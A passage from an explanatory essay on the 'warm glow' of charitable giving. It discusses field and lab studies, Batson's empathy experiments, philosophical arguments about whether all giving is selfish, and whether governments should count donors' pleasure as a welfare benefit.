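The Alaskan result may not extend to other good deeds. In *The warm glow of sustainable and charitable consumption is not enough to motivate behaviour*, Albrecht, Greene and Dolnicar (2025) studied shopping for second-hand clothes, which can feel good because it reduces waste and, in a charity shop, raises money for a cause. Survey responses suggested that messages about these good feelings could increase second-hand shopping by up to 16 per cent. In real charity shops, the same kind of message worked no better than one that only attracted attention.

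The difference between the survey and shop results is a reason for caution about studies that only ask people what they would do. It doesn't undermine the Alaskan experiment, which measured actual donations and in which the appeal about recipients also attracted attention. A small warm glow is also less likely to sway a shopper, who has to find a coat that fits at a price she likes, than someone filling in a form that already lists charities.

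Köbrich Leon and Schobin (2023), in *Get the happiness out*, induced positive emotions unrelated to giving and found no significant effect on total donations, although more of the money went to the charity hosting the experiment. This result is not evidence for or against the idea that people give in order to feel good, because someone who expects giving to improve her mood has no special reason to give more when she already feels good.

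### Does warm glow make all giving selfish?

Some people conclude from warm glow that nobody is really generous. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who gives freely is doing what she most wants to do.
2. Doing what one most wants to do brings satisfaction.
3. Anyone who gets satisfaction from an act does it for the sake of that satisfaction.
4. An act done for the sake of one's own satisfaction is selfish.
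5. Therefore all giving is selfish.

The opening premise is true if "most wants" means only that she ranks giving above the alternatives, which is all that utility means in economics. But then the premise doesn't specify what she wants. Every wish belongs to the person who has it, and hers may still be for someone else to eat.

Getting what one wants is different from feeling satisfied, and the premise about satisfaction confuses the two. A man who leaves money to a hospital in his will gets what he wants after he dies, when he can feel nothing. Living donors often feel satisfied, but we have to ask them to find out, because we can't infer it from their choice to give.

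The step from satisfaction to motive is the weakest. The man at the canal was elated, but that was not why he jumped in. The eighteenth-century English bishop and philosopher Joseph Butler gave another reason to reject this step, which is that people enjoy getting things because they already want them. A woman who is pleased that a hungry child has eaten must have cared whether the child ate, since otherwise the news would not have pleased her. Her pleasure is therefore evidence that she cares about someone besides herself.

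Butler's reply has limits. In 1992 the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that a desire for something else can depend on a desire for pleasure. A woman might have learned that caring about hungry children makes her life more enjoyable, and keep caring for that reason. Nor does every pleasure in giving require concern for the recipient. A man with pure warm glow may enjoy thinking of himself as generous without ever wondering what his money achieved. But these objections show only that some people may give for their own pleasure, while the argument Butler was answering was supposed to show that everyone is selfish.

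### Batson's tests of empathy

The social psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades testing whether empathy for someone in need leads people to help for that person's sake or for their own. In a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, 44 women watched another student, Elaine, apparently receive painful electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape. The researchers then offered each woman the chance to take Elaine's place.

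Some of the women could leave after watching two of the ten rounds, and others would have to watch them all. Someone who helps only to end her own distress should leave if she can. To vary how much the women empathised with Elaine, the researchers led some to believe that her values and interests were like their own, and others to believe that they were very different.

| Elaine seemed | Helped when leaving was easy | Helped when leaving was hard |
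|---|---|---|
| Different | 18% | 64% |
| Similar | 91% | 82% |

Most of the women who thought Elaine was different from them left when they could. Those who thought she was similar stayed to help, so escaping an unpleasant sight can hardly have been their main aim. They might still have wanted to avoid feeling guilty later, or to enjoy having helped.

A 1988 experiment by Batson and colleagues tested whether empathy makes people want the satisfaction of helping. Participants expected a chance to save another person from electric shocks, but some then learned that the person would no longer receive any. If empathic participants wanted that satisfaction, they should have been less pleased by this news than by helping the person themselves. Those who felt the most empathy were about equally pleased either way, as a pure altruist would be.

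In 1997 Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed that empathy leads to helping because it comes with a sense of oneness, in which people see part of themselves in the other person. On this view, the helper is partly helping herself. A sense of connection does seem to matter to donors, since in Bianchi and colleagues' second study it was the strongest predictor of how much pleasure givers felt. But a woman who takes Elaine's shocks because she feels close to Elaine still gets hurt herself, so her choice is selfish only in a very loose sense.

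Batson's experiments are evidence against the claim that all helping is selfish, but they cannot show how common altruism is among donors. His participants faced one person in immediate trouble, whereas many donors never see anyone their money helps and may feel little empathy when they give.

### Can anyone aim at the glow?

The social theorist Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that some states come about only as by-products of trying to do something else. Someone who tries to be spontaneous, for example, fails because she is trying. He later applied the idea to warm glow. He named the effect after the Vicomte de Valmont in the novel *Les Liaisons dangereuses*, who helps a poor family so that the woman he wants to seduce will hear of it, and is surprised by how much he enjoys helping.

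A donor can feel good about her generosity only if she believes she was generous. If she knows she gave solely to feel good about herself, she has little reason to. The warm glow is therefore available only to people who give for someone else's sake, or think they do.

A donor can still get the feeling she wants by deceiving herself about her motives. She can also arrange her life so that the feeling comes without her chasing it, for example by volunteering each week at a hospice where she soon comes to care about the patients. Elster's point also does not apply to every reward, because someone who gives to be thanked may enjoy the thanks while knowing why she gave. The Alaskan appeal openly promoted the benefit to donors and still raised gifts. Donors who already care about a cause can presumably welcome a good feeling as an extra reason to give without spoiling the feeling.

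### Should governments count the pleasure?

Whether giving is pleasant also matters to governments, which must decide whether to fund good causes through taxes or encourage donations. Suppose a town can fund a clinic through either a tax or an appeal for donations, and each dollar the clinic spends is worth $2 to its patients. The tax would raise $100,000, for a net benefit of $100,000. The appeal would raise $90,000, for a net benefit of $90,000, but would also give donors a warm glow that they value at $15,000. The appeal is better only if the town counts that warm glow as a benefit, which brings the appeal's total to $105,000.

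Harbaugh and colleagues see warm glow as an argument for encouraging voluntary giving, because a donor gets a reward that she would not get from paying the same amount in tax. Welfare economists normally count whatever people enjoy without asking whether they ought to enjoy it, so it seems arbitrary to count the pleasure of an evening at the theatre but not the pleasure of donating to the theatre.

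In a 2006 study of how governments should tax private contributions to public goods, the economist Peter Diamond worked through the problem with and without warm glow. He argued that even if warm glow helps to predict donations, it does not automatically belong in a measure of social welfare. If it is counted, a government that could easily feed everyone might leave some people hungry so that donors could have the satisfaction of feeding them. The value of the glow is also unstable. In Ferguson and Flynn's experiment, the average gift fell by more than half when students could also take money from the charity, and few people would want a town's budget to depend on which options donors are given.

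Even if a government leaves warm glow out of the welfare calculation, it still needs to know how far donations will fall when it raises a grant, and a model without warm glow will often predict this badly. The dispute is about whether β also measures a benefit to the donor, and the experiments give a reason for doubt. Someone who gives to avoid guilt or an awkward refusal can have the same β as someone who loves giving, even though she would rather nobody had asked. In DellaVigna and colleagues' experiment, for example, the solicitors left the average household worse off. A government that counts the pleasure of giving should therefore subtract the discomfort of being asked. It cannot work out either amount from the size of gifts alone, because both motives make gifts larger.
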